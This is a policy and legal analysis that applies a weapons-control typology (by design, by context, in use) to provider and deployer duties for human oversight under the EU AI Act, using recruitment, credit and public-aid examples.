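# Human control by design, by context and in use: sorting provider and deployer duties under the EU AI Act

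## The weapons report's three types of control, and whom the AI Act regulates

Human control over an automated system means that people can decide what the system may do, follow what it is doing, and stop it. The European Union's main law on the subject is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024. For AI systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, the Act requires *human oversight*, meaning that people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system in use. The provider, broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14). The deployer, broadly the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people (Article 26).

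A company can tell from this which duties are its own, but it is harder to see what kind of control each duty produces and whether all the duties together leave anybody in control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) provides a classification that helps. It sorts the ways people can control an autonomous weapon into three types: limits on the weapon's own parameters, limits on the environment where it operates, and interaction between people and the machine. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues wrote the report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, but its conclusions do not commit either body.

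For the AI Act, this report uses shorter names for three layers of control. *Control by design* covers limits and functions that someone builds into a system before handing it over, and most closely matches the weapons report's controls on parameters. *Control by context* covers limits on the place, time, population and conditions of use, and most closely matches control of the environment. *Control in use* means that people supervise a running system and can intervene, which is close to the weapons report's control through human–machine interaction. The match is rough in places because of how the weapons experts arrived at their types.

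### Weapons that the environment triggers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. They include air-defence systems that pick out and shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems that defend vehicles against rockets. Boulanin and colleagues count landmines among the oldest and crudest examples.

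The difficulty is that a person switches the weapon on, but something in the surroundings triggers it, such as a heat signature or a moving shape that fits the target profile in the weapon's software. When users activate the weapon, they therefore do not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Hours may pass before it fires, or months with some weapons.

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. They must distinguish combatants from civilians, hold back if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. Boulanin and colleagues describe three ways in which an autonomous weapon makes these duties hard to fulfil. First, the weapon works from technical indicators, but whether harm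 is "excessive" is a value judgement that cannot be reduced to a number. Second, the facts can change after activation. Soldiers may leave a house, so that it stops being a military objective, or civilians may walk up to a target that stood alone an hour before. Third, users can limit only the effects they can foresee. The effects of even a simple rule-based weapon are hard to foresee because the same output has different consequences in different surroundings, and the effects of a weapon that keeps learning after activation are harder still to foresee.

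On one legal view, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not the sensors have found them. This is a demanding choice, because the user's assumptions about the area at activation must stay true until the weapon stops, or someone must notice when they no longer are.

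The weapons report gives ethical as well as legal reasons for human control. A person's decision can be distant from its consequences in time, space and understanding. People at such a distance may come to feel that the machine is responsible, an effect researchers call the moral buffer. Armed forces also have a more practical reason to want control, because a weapon that its operators cannot predict endangers their own side.

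The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent group of researchers, gave the diplomats an example of why a weapon's function alone does not determine how much control it needs. In the example, two systems select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision may be enough for the interceptor. Before a counterattack, however, somebody has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement, because the source may be next to a school. Both systems have the same degree of autonomy, so a definition of autonomy would not distinguish them.

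### Two requirements and three types of control

The three types came out of a workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in Stockholm in June 2019, where participants disagreed about what limits autonomy. One camp held that only technology does, so the more sophisticated the weapon, the less control its user needs during an attack. The other held that the law requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the two camps could still agree on a minimum of three practical measures, which are the three types. The list is therefore based on what both camps were prepared to ask of a user, not on a theory of what control is. That is part of its appeal, but also a reason to expect some unclear boundaries between the types.

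What the measures are for is clearer. Boulanin and colleagues formulate two requirements:

1. The user must have reasonable certainty about the effects of the weapon in the specific environment of use. This takes an understanding of the weapon and an understanding of the place.
2. The user must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack, and so needs effective influence over what the weapon does in it.

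A user who meets only one of these conditions does not have control in the report's sense. For example, someone might be quite sure what a weapon will do but have no real part in the decision to use it, or might be able to veto the use of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

*Controls on the parameters of use* restrict the weapon itself. Designers and users can limit the type of target, for example to tanks or munitions, and narrow the target profile with criteria such as weight, speed or electromagnetic signature. They can confine the weapon to an area, limit how long it stays active, restrict its effects, and add schools and hospitals to a no-strike list. They can also add fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area. The weakness of these controls is that a technical profile describes how something appears to a sensor,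 while legal protection depends on what a person or object is doing. A truck, for example, has the same profile whether it carries ammunition or refugees.

*Controls on the environment* change or select the surroundings. The user can restrict the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it is active. At sea and in the air, the user may declare and enforce an exclusion zone; on land, they may use barriers, warning signs or voice warnings. Armies fenced and marked minefields for the same purpose, but these measures failed to keep civilians safe, and in 1997 states banned anti-personnel mines. Boulanin and colleagues add that it will be hard to exclude civilians effectively from populated areas, and that emptying an area does not release the user from the duty to judge each attack.

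Limits on time and space fall between these two types. iPRAW called such limits "boxed autonomy" and noted that they may help an operator contain the trouble a system causes, but do not make the system more predictable. Planners in any field could use this point.

*Controls through human–machine interaction* let people supervise the weapon and intervene by vetoing a target, aborting a task or switching the weapon off. In the literature, this is called having a human on the loop. If a human is in the loop, directly choosing and firing at each target, the weapon is remote-controlled, not autonomous. Boulanin and colleagues use a four-step scale from Daniele Amoroso and co-authors: people deliberate before every use of force; the system offers a list of targets and people choose from it; the system picks a target and people approve it; the system picks and fires unless people object. Nominally,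 only the last is an autonomous weapon. But if the people choosing or approving targets simply accept the machine's calculation without scrutiny, the middle two are also autonomous weapons and only appear to be remote-controlled.

Effective supervision needs constant awareness of the situation and enough time to act, and people are poor at maintaining that awareness. Boulanin and colleagues describe the known failures. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and it grows as the machine proves reliable, because operators turn their attention elsewhere. Operators who trust the machine too little ignore correct information, and the researchers cite the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 as an example. Operators who have been watching quietly for hours may be unable to grasp the situation in time when a crisis comes. The researchers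 link that problem to two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot batteries were involved in attacks on friendly forces.

One remedy is more people with clearer jobs. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research the report cites, worked out a safe ratio of people to machines:

$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$

Here $N_h$ is the number of people needed, $N_v$ the number of vehicles, $N_p$ the number of payloads on those vehicles, and the extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload takes three people, and four such vehicles take nine. Faults go unnoticed if there are fewer people than this, while too many people make coordination harder and put more of them in harm's way. In this formula each additional machine adds at least one supervisor, which limits how far autonomy can reduce staff.

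The amount of each type of control an attack needs depends on the weapon, the environment and the user. The workshop tested this on fictional but realistic cases on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination of the three types that suited every case.

The weapon's variables are its type of target, type of effect, mobility, sensors, complexity, and how long it runs by itself. Target type matters most clearly. A weapon used against people probably needs human supervision in every case, because a soldier can surrender in a second and no fence or target profile will detect it. A weapon used against objects might not need supervision in a few narrow settings. The longer a weapon runs by itself, the tighter its other limits need to be, partly because conditions change and partly because the supervisor's attention fades.

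Boulanin and colleagues ask whether the user can predict, observe and control the environment, and whether an adversary is operating in it. An adversary who jams the communication link removes human supervision, so a plan that depends on supervision needs a fallback, such as a tight limit on targets and a fail-safe.

The user's side covers physical and cognitive ability, understanding of the system, and how several users divide control. A supervisor cannot keep up with a salvo of incoming missiles, so control in that case has to rely more on limits on parameters and surroundings. Dividing control among several people can strengthen it, as in the staffing formula, or weaken it so much that each person assumes someone else is responsible.

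### When each measure applies

The report also sorts control measures by time. One figure sets the three types of control against three stages (design, deployment and use) and shows six groups of measures, because not every type has measures at every stage. Human–machine interaction has measures at all three. Designers provide a mechanism for supervision, intervention and deactivation; someone sets the terms of supervision for the mission; and people then supervise and, if necessary, intervene. The weapon's parameters have two groups of measures. Designers limit the target profile, make it possible to set bounds in space and time, and install fail-safes, and someone sets the actual bounds before the attack. The environment has only one group: understanding the situation as it develops, keeping protected people and objects out, and enforcing the exclusion zone. These measures have to be taken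 by someone dealing with a particular place, and a designer can only anticipate the kind of place.

In 2018 the governmental experts described a weapon's life as a series of phases, from the first study through development, acquisition and deployment to use and later assessment. Boulanin and colleagues object to the habit of treating these phases as equally important steps in a sequence. They would start from the specific attack, ask what control the user needs there, and work backwards to what the designers must build and the testers must check.

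The terms "control by design" and "control in use" come from a different scheme, iPRAW's. In its statement to the experts, the panel described human control as situational understanding and options for intervention, in the design and in the use of a system. A formula such as "by design, by context and in use" therefore combines two labels for when people exercise control with context, which is one of the things they can control.

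The merger is convenient, but it leaves some measures that fit two categories. The clearest example is a stop button, which an engineer installs months before a supervisor presses it. Similarly, the manufacturer may fix a time limit in the software, or the user may choose one for each use. The original typology has the same problem, since Boulanin and colleagues say that controls on the environment overlap with controls on parameters. A workable rule is to classify by the act and who performs it. Building the button or the fixed time limit is control by design. Deciding when, where and on whom the system runs is control by context, even if the decision ends up as a software setting. Watching the system and pressing the button is control in use.

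### How the types combine

Boulanin and colleagues expect nearly every situation to need all three types, and they give two rules for combining them.

The first lets a strong type of control offset a weak one. If the weapon acts too fast to supervise easily, the user can narrow the targets and clear the area. If the area is unpredictable and nobody can clear it, the weapon needs tighter restrictions and closer supervision. The whole combination must always give the user reasonable certainty about the effects and keep a human decision behind the use of force.

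The other rule, which limits this trade, is that human involvement at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the point of use. However careful they are, the people who design, legally review and test a weapon cannot judge a particular attack, because they cannot see the circumstances in which it will happen. The report quotes the ICRC, which told the experts in 2019 that control at the development stage alone, or "control in design", will not be sufficient because real operational environments vary too much.

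The report accepts that in some narrow circumstances a weapon for use against objects may need no supervisor while it runs. This is compatible with the rule on substituting one type of control for another, even though earlier measures seem to replace later ones, because "point of use" covers more than the seconds before firing. A commander who examines a particular stretch of sea that day, confirms that it is empty of civilian ships, sets the boundaries and activates the weapon for an hour has made a judgement about a specific attack. The manufacturer who programmed the weapon to fire only at warships has not, because it could not have known those circumstances. One type of control may therefore replace another as long as somebody who knows the actual circumstances makes the decision.

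### Where the weapons talks stand

States have not turned any of this into binding rules. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Most of the discussion takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a final report with elements of a possible instrument. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

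The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting the week after, records how the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the outcome. By his account, the elements characterise the weapons and affirm that humanitarian law applies to them. They require human judgement and control to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully, and specify how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances. That last condition is close to the "reasonable certainty" of the 2020 report, but the elements do not include the report's three types of control.

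The key phrase changed between drafts. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September version has "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer comes before "control". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the older wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In the United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption, Türkiye's delegate reads the phrase more narrowly, saying that it sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not call for constant direct control in every phase of use. Russia accepts that human control matters and wants each state to choose the forms and methods.

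Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone from the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the text fell short of the progress states had made during the talks, but gave them enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

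They did not begin. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the November review conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. It left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework open until the drafting ends. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. For now, the three types of control are therefore an analytical tool with no legal force of their own, even for weapons.

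### Whom the AI Act regulates

Discussion of the two fields has begun to overlap. UNODA's programme for the September session includes a side event comparing the AI Act with South Korea's framework law on AI, to see how "human judgment and control" could work in practice.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body is involved. The exclusion does not extend to other uses of the same system. If an army buys a surveillance system and a police force later uses it in a city, the Act applies to the police use, and under recital 24 the police force should make sure that the system complies.

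Most of the Act's requirements concern *high-risk AI systems*. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to check. Lifts and toys are among these products. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The listed uses include recruitment and credit scoring. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

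A *provider* is whoever builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A *deployer* is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The recruiter who reads the ranking is neither, because he or she works under the bank's authority, though the bank may assign the recruiter to oversee the system. A bank that builds the tool itself and starts using it under its own name is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of both. The job applicants are *affected persons*, because the system's output is about them or someone uses it to their detriment.

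In the weapons report, the "users" are everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, and they normally belong to one chain of command. A provider and a deployer, by contrast, are separate organisations with a contract between them, and the provider may never see the place where its system runs.

Two further definitions cover the information that passes from provider to deployer. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies for the system in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the specific context and conditions of use. The *instructions for use* are the information that the provider must give deployers about the system's purpose, limits and performance, and the measures for human oversight. The provider therefore describes the context of use before any particular deployer is involved, and the deployer later has to check its own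 circumstances against that description.

Much in the AI Act depends on a system's purpose, as stated by the provider, whereas the weapons experts in the GGE characterised autonomous weapons by what they are capable of doing. The group's chair put that test on record at its last session, according to the United Nations transcript, and the group did not adopt proposals based on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. Considering purpose lets a regulator distinguish a camera that counts visitors from one that identifies them, even if the hardware is identical. The drawback is that the legal description of a system may be narrower than what the system can do in a deployer's hands.

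The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on responsibilities along the supply chain, but sets no deadline. These are separate from the guidelines under Article 6, which concern whether a system is high-risk. An auditor using guidance on Article 14 or 26 should check which set it comes from and whether the Commission has adopted it or only published a draft for comment. Even adopted guidelines would not bind the courts, so the articles themselves are a safer basis for a control plan.

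## Matching each AI Act duty to a type of control

To plan human control over a high-risk system, or to audit it, someone has to know which type of control each duty in the AI Act produces. A grid makes this visible. Its columns are the three types of control, and its rows are the moments at which somebody can act: design, deployment and use. Each cell holds an article of the Act, the party that owes the duty, and how firmly the duty applies. Filling in the grid takes four steps:

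1. List every limit, function or task that should keep people in control of the system.
2. Choose the column by asking what makes the measure work. A limit that the system itself enforces is control by design. A limit that somebody sets by choosing or arranging the setting is control by context. A limit that depends on a person acting while the system runs is control in use.
3. Choose the row by asking when somebody has to act.
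4. Find the article that requires the measure and the party that owes it, and mark the duty as binding, conditional or absent.

"Binding" means that every provider or every deployer of a high-risk system owes the duty. "Conditional" means that only some of them do, or that the duty depends on a particular fact.

The rows need to follow one party's timeline because providers and deployers divide a system's life differently, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains. For the provider, a system is in operation from its release to customers until its retirement. Within that period, each deployer has its own cycle of setting up the system, running it, inspecting the results and adjusting. The grid uses the deployer's timeline. Design ends when the provider hands the system over, deployment lasts until the system handles its first real case, and use is everything after that.

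### The nine cells

The entries follow the European Commission's online text of *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 10* on data, *Article 13* on instructions for use, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers, and *Article 27* on the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must make before they first use a system. The July 2026 amendments, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises, did not change the passages from Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14. Articles 26 and 27 are worth checking against the current consolidated text before anyone relies on them.

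| Moment | Control by design | Control by context | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Art. 9(5): reduce risks through the design. Provider. Binding. | Arts. 10(4) and 13(3): fit the data to the intended setting and describe the intended purpose. Provider. Binding. | Art. 14(1) and (4): make the system possible to oversee. Provider. Binding. |
| Deployment | Art. 26(1): set the system up as the instructions say. Deployer. Conditional on what they specify. | Art. 27: assess the effects in the actual setting. Some deployers. Conditional; absent for most private employers. | Art. 26(2): assign competent overseers. Deployer. Binding. |
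| Use | Art. 9(2): keep reviewing the risks and the measures against them. Provider. Binding. | Art. 26(4): use relevant and representative input data. Deployers that control the input. Conditional. | Art. 26(5): monitor the system and suspend it if it may present a risk. Deployer. Binding. |

In the design row, the provider owes all three duties, and all are binding. The duty in the context cell is limited, however. The training data must take account of the setting only as far as the intended purpose requires, and under Article 9(5) the provider need only consider the "presumable context". A vendor can say that its CV-ranking tool is meant for graduate office jobs and train it accordingly, but it cannot see whether a bank later uses the tool on applicants for cleaning jobs. Article 9(3) also limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical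 information, which excludes any risk that only the bank's choice of applicants can reduce.

The deployer owes all the duties in the deployment row, but some apply only in certain cases. Every deployer must assign overseers. The duty to configure the system depends on the instructions. The bank must keep a certain filter switched on if the instructions require it, but has nothing to comply with if they mention no settings. The impact assessment in Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private bodies that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private bank must therefore assess its credit-scoring system but not its CV-ranking tool. The bank may still face a limit on context for the CV tool, because the vendor, without knowing the bank, can restrict the tool to graduate jobs in the instructions, which Article 26(1)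 obliges the bank to follow.

Even a deployer that must make the assessment need only describe how long and how often it will run the system and which groups the system is likely to affect. Article 27 sets no maximum for any of these. EU lawmakers wrote a firmer rule for live facial recognition. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police who use it in public places must observe "temporal, geographic and personal limitations".

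In the use row, the provider must still manage risk throughout the system's life. The deployer must monitor the system's operation and suspend the system if it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk. The duty on input data belongs in the context cell because the choice of input determines whose cases the system handles. Article 26(4) imposes that duty only on deployers that control the input. Deployers that made an impact assessment must also update it when circumstances change. A private employer whose applicant pool changes has no such assessment and would have to notice the problem through general monitoring.

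The grid has a binding duty in every cell for control in use, in two cells for control by design, and in one for control by context. The duty for control by context falls on the provider, before anyone knows where the system will actually be used. In the weapons report, by contrast, measures on the environment are the responsibility of people dealing with a particular place.

### Testing the sorting rule on a time limit

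Time limits are a good test of the rule, because Boulanin and colleagues count them under both parameters and environment.

Governments have not settled the question either. *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence* (Kowalczewska, 2024) compares the AI Act with two sets of proposals that states made in the weapons talks. In 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden listed limits on time and space among the measures for the deployment phase. In 2023, a group that included Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States listed limits on duration and geographical scope among the measures for development, along with self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms.

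Suppose a university uses an AI system to flag suspected cheating in exams, which is a high-risk use. If the vendor built the software to shut down after three hours and the customer cannot change this, that is control by design. If the university decides to run the system only during the June written exams, from nine to twelve, that is control by context. If an invigilator switches it off when the last student leaves, that is control in use.

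Under the rule, the time limit falls into both categories when the university types "12:00" into a timer that the vendor supplied, because the limit is then two measures. The vendor's timer is control by design, and the university's choice of noon is control by context. The timer may have a bug, or noon may be a bad choice because some students have extra time. An auditor would want a test record for the timer and a dated decision for the hours. If the plan also relies on the invigilator, there should be a rota.

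Baum and Laux reach a similar boundary by different reasoning. They use the term "anticipatory" involvement for people setting limits before a system runs, and ask how this differs from ordinary design, since every design choice constrains what a system does later. They answer that the limit must apply to a system already in service and concern a specific deployment, and that people must be able to revise it in light of experience. The university's choice of noon meets all three conditions, and the vendor's fixed three hours meets none of them.

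Some settings have nothing to do with place, time or population. If the university raises the score at which the system flags a student, the system enforces the new threshold, but the place, time and population stay the same. This is still control by design, although the deployer completes it, which puts it in the deployment row. Without that row, the rule would work badly because every adjustable setting would seem to be part of either the vendor's product or the supervisor's job.

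### How context loses its owner

Article 14 is addressed to the provider and Article 26 to the deployer, but the provider also has duties while the system runs, and the deployer has settings to choose before it runs. Assigning design to the provider and use to the deployer therefore gets some duties wrong. More seriously, it leaves nobody responsible for deciding where, when and on whom the system runs, because the provider expects deployers to stay within the setting it described, and deployers expect a product that has passed its checks to suit their own case.

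The weapons report does not fill all nine cells either, but unlike the two-way pairing, it keeps the environment as a separate type of control with its own tasks.

In armed forces, these tasks fall to the commander. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among software developers, commanders and operators. The commander decides whether to deploy a weapon and may restrict it to a defined area, certain categories of target or a limited period. According to the article, these decisions can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and operators in some ways have the least control of the three groups.

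In a company, the nearest equivalent to the commander is the manager who decides that the CV tool will rank applicants for every branch instead of only one. Under the AI Act, this manager is part of the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to particular people, but it does not require the deployer to name anyone as responsible for the choice of setting, and it expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. So a company can comply with the article and still be unable to say who made that choice. A control plan can easily fix this by adding a name and a date to each context cell.

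The seven states behind the 2022 weapons proposal, six of them EU members, wanted the people who deploy a weapon system to define its mission, types of target and limits in time and space. The AI Act has no equivalent duty for deployers in general.

### Objections to borrowing from the weapons debate

The comparison is limited partly because the two fields rest on different kinds of law. Humanitarian law sets out what the people who carry out an attack must judge, while the AI Act grew out of product-safety law, which mainly governs what may go on the market. Kowalczewska notes that the military rules emphasize users, particularly commanders, more than providers. Kowalczewska also considers humanitarian law the firmer framework because it deals with specific actions such as targeting, while the Act addresses businesses that want to sell in the EU.

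Deployers do have duties of their own, but many of them are in other laws. Article 26(3) leaves those duties intact, so an employer that unlawfully rejects an applicant is still responsible for discrimination, whatever the CV tool recommended. A weaker reply is that the Act is more than market law. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator's overview, lists both the internal market and data protection as treaty bases for the Act, but the data-protection basis supports only rules on certain uses of AI by law enforcement.

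The objection still holds in one respect, because an overseer cannot use the grid to decide which outputs to reject. Article 14 requires that the overseer can override the system, but the grounds for doing so have to come from employment, equality or consumer law. A complete plan would list those grounds next to the overseer's task.

The difference in legal basis also affects which cells national law can strengthen. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the provider's duties are fully harmonised so that systems can circulate freely across the EU, but that the impact assessment for public bodies is a minimum that national authorities may exceed. If that is right, the context cell may contain more requirements for a public deployer in one country than in another, while the provider's cells stay the same.

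A more basic difficulty is that controlling the environment in war often means keeping people away from the weapon, but a recruitment or credit system exists to judge people. Moving someone out of the system's reach also may not protect them the way staying outside an exclusion zone protects a civilian, because an applicant whom the bank leaves out of its credit system may get no loan.

The type still makes sense if it means selection instead of clearance. A deployer can restrict a system to the groups and cases for which it has evidence that the system works, and send everyone else to a human decision-maker. Article 13 partly supports this by requiring the instructions to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. The human route has to be a real alternative, because if applicants sent there wait three months longer, the deployer has replaced one harm with another.

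This difference also affects how much each type of control can achieve. A CV tool is far less dangerous than a weapon aimed at people, but part of the case for always supervising such weapons also applies to it. The software processes a two-year gap in a CV the same way whether the applicant was ill, in prison or raising a child. Limits on design and context can reduce the resulting errors, but somebody still has to look at the individual case.

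The last objection is that a state can direct the design, legal review and use of a weapon together, while a provider and a deployer have only a contract between them. Boulanin and colleagues describe how trials with a weapon's future users can show that the planned controls do not work for them, early enough to change the controls before deployment. Legal reviewers can help engineers on both the buying and the supplying side turn legal requirements into design decisions. Under the AI Act, Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, but Article 26 does not require the deployer to run its own trial.

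Armies also buy from private companies, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, but armies can write the specification and refuse delivery. A large bank can do some of this too, by asking for a pilot on its own past applicants and for results on the groups it expects. After the sale, deployers must report certain risks and serious incidents to the provider. A deployer can also become a provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* points out that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it meets the criteria in Article 25(1), for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system.

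Even so, a small firm that buys a standard product cannot order a redesign, so it has to find out before buying whether the system fits. Afterwards, it can still limit the system's use to fewer vacancies or a shorter period without anyone's consent.

### Whether control before activation is enough

Another view in the weapons debate would make the column for control in use partly unnecessary. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, arguing that they can be under "meaningful human control" if people set the right limits beforehand. The campaign group Article 36 brought that phrase into the debate.

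Wood argues that if people had to take part in each attack or watch over it, many anti-missile systems would be impermissible, although few people object to them. Long-range artillery would also be hard to justify, because the gunner cannot call back a shell. Wood concludes that such a requirement is a disguised ban.

Wood also denies that a system has to respond to its user's moral reasons to be under control. Wood's example is an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and could fall ill if the room is too cold. A smart thermostat that detects its owner's thick sweater will lower the temperature, because it has no information about the colleague. In Wood's view, the owner still has control of the thermostat but has forgotten something, and is responsible for that.

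On this account, people control a system by narrowing the range of things it can do. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. They can also add a camera, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and load a list of markings it must not attack. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood says that people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. They must still understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

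Much of this is compatible with the weapons report's rule that earlier control cannot replace control at the point of use. Wood's users plan a particular operation and know the place, so they judge a specific attack. The disagreement is about how much certainty control requires. Wood holds that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. Boulanin and colleagues would deny that such a person has control, because nobody could be reasonably certain of the effects. Wood's concept works well for deciding whom to blame, but it is less useful to an auditor, who wants to know whether harm is likely.

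For high-risk systems, the AI Act does not accept limits set beforehand as a full substitute for oversight during use, because Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. Civilian use gives another reason for caution about such limits. Wood's users plan one operation, while an employer may run the same CV tool on thousands of applicants over several years, so the assumptions behind the original limits go out of date. Baum and Laux make revision a condition of anticipatory control, which seems the right amendment to Wood's argument for systems that run continuously. With that amendment, the argument is a good reason to take the context column seriously, because people who know the circumstances can still decide at that stage what the system will do.

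Wood's other distinction, between systems that extend a person's will and systems that lead people to hand it over, fits the AI Act less easily. A weapon extends a commander's will when it carries out the commander's decision about what to attack. Wood's main example of the second kind is decision-support software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The recommendation arrives before the person has thought about the case and frames how they think about it afterward. People who trust the software more than themselves then approve what it proposes. They formally make every decision but control very little, and Wood argues that this can do at least as much harm as an autonomous weapon.

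Recruitment and credit tools often work this way, with a ranking or score that a person confirms. Baum and Laux separate that person's role from oversight. Someone whose approval the process needs is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it, ready to step in. One person can do both jobs, but a click on "approve" is not evidence of oversight. Wood allows that design and training can make decision-support software better or worse in this respect. Auditors filling in the cells for control in use should therefore ask whether the recruiter read the application before or after seeing the ranking.

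## Control by design: what the provider builds and hands over

In hiring software, the vendor's screen design largely determines whether a recruiter reads an application before or after seeing its ranking. A provider makes many such choices before any deployer signs a contract, and they determine what an overseer can later see, change and stop. Articles 9, 13 and 14 of the AI Act govern these choices. This section uses the example of a hypothetical firm whose software recommends how much financial aid a town should grant each family that applies. The Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. A caseworker makes the final decision.

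### Reducing risk before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and repeat this process as experience from the market comes in. The provider must consider the intended purpose and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions call for individual review, a caseworker who approves forty recommendations in a row without opening a file is misusing the software in a way the provider should have foreseen.

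Article 9(5) lists the measures in a sequence:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate.
3. It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

EU law on medical devices has a similar list and states that the steps are in order of priority. Article 9(5) does not say this, but its second step covers only risks that the provider cannot eliminate, so the provider has to try design first.

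Suppose tests show that the aid software underestimates the needs of self-employed families, because their income varies and most of the training data came from employees. The vendor could collect better data, or program the software to give no recommendation for these families. If neither removes the problem, the vendor could add a warning that sends the remaining doubtful cases to a senior caseworker. As a last step, it could add a paragraph to the manual and provide an hour of training. Each step depends more than the one before on town hall staff remembering what to do.

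Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not set an acceptable level. *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that write standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The draft treats risk as having two components, the probability and severity of harm. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for accepting a risk but expressly leaves the acceptable level open. An engineer designing a machine guard can consult accident statistics, but no comparable figure exists for how many families a town may wrongly refuse. The draft's annex on risk acceptance criteria for fundamental rights is informative and therefore not binding.

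Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, so the provider can't choose the pass mark after seeing the result. But the provider chooses the metrics, and they may all concern the software. For example, the vendor could test whether the aid recommendations match sound past decisions in 95% of cases without testing whether a caseworker notices the errors in the other 5%.

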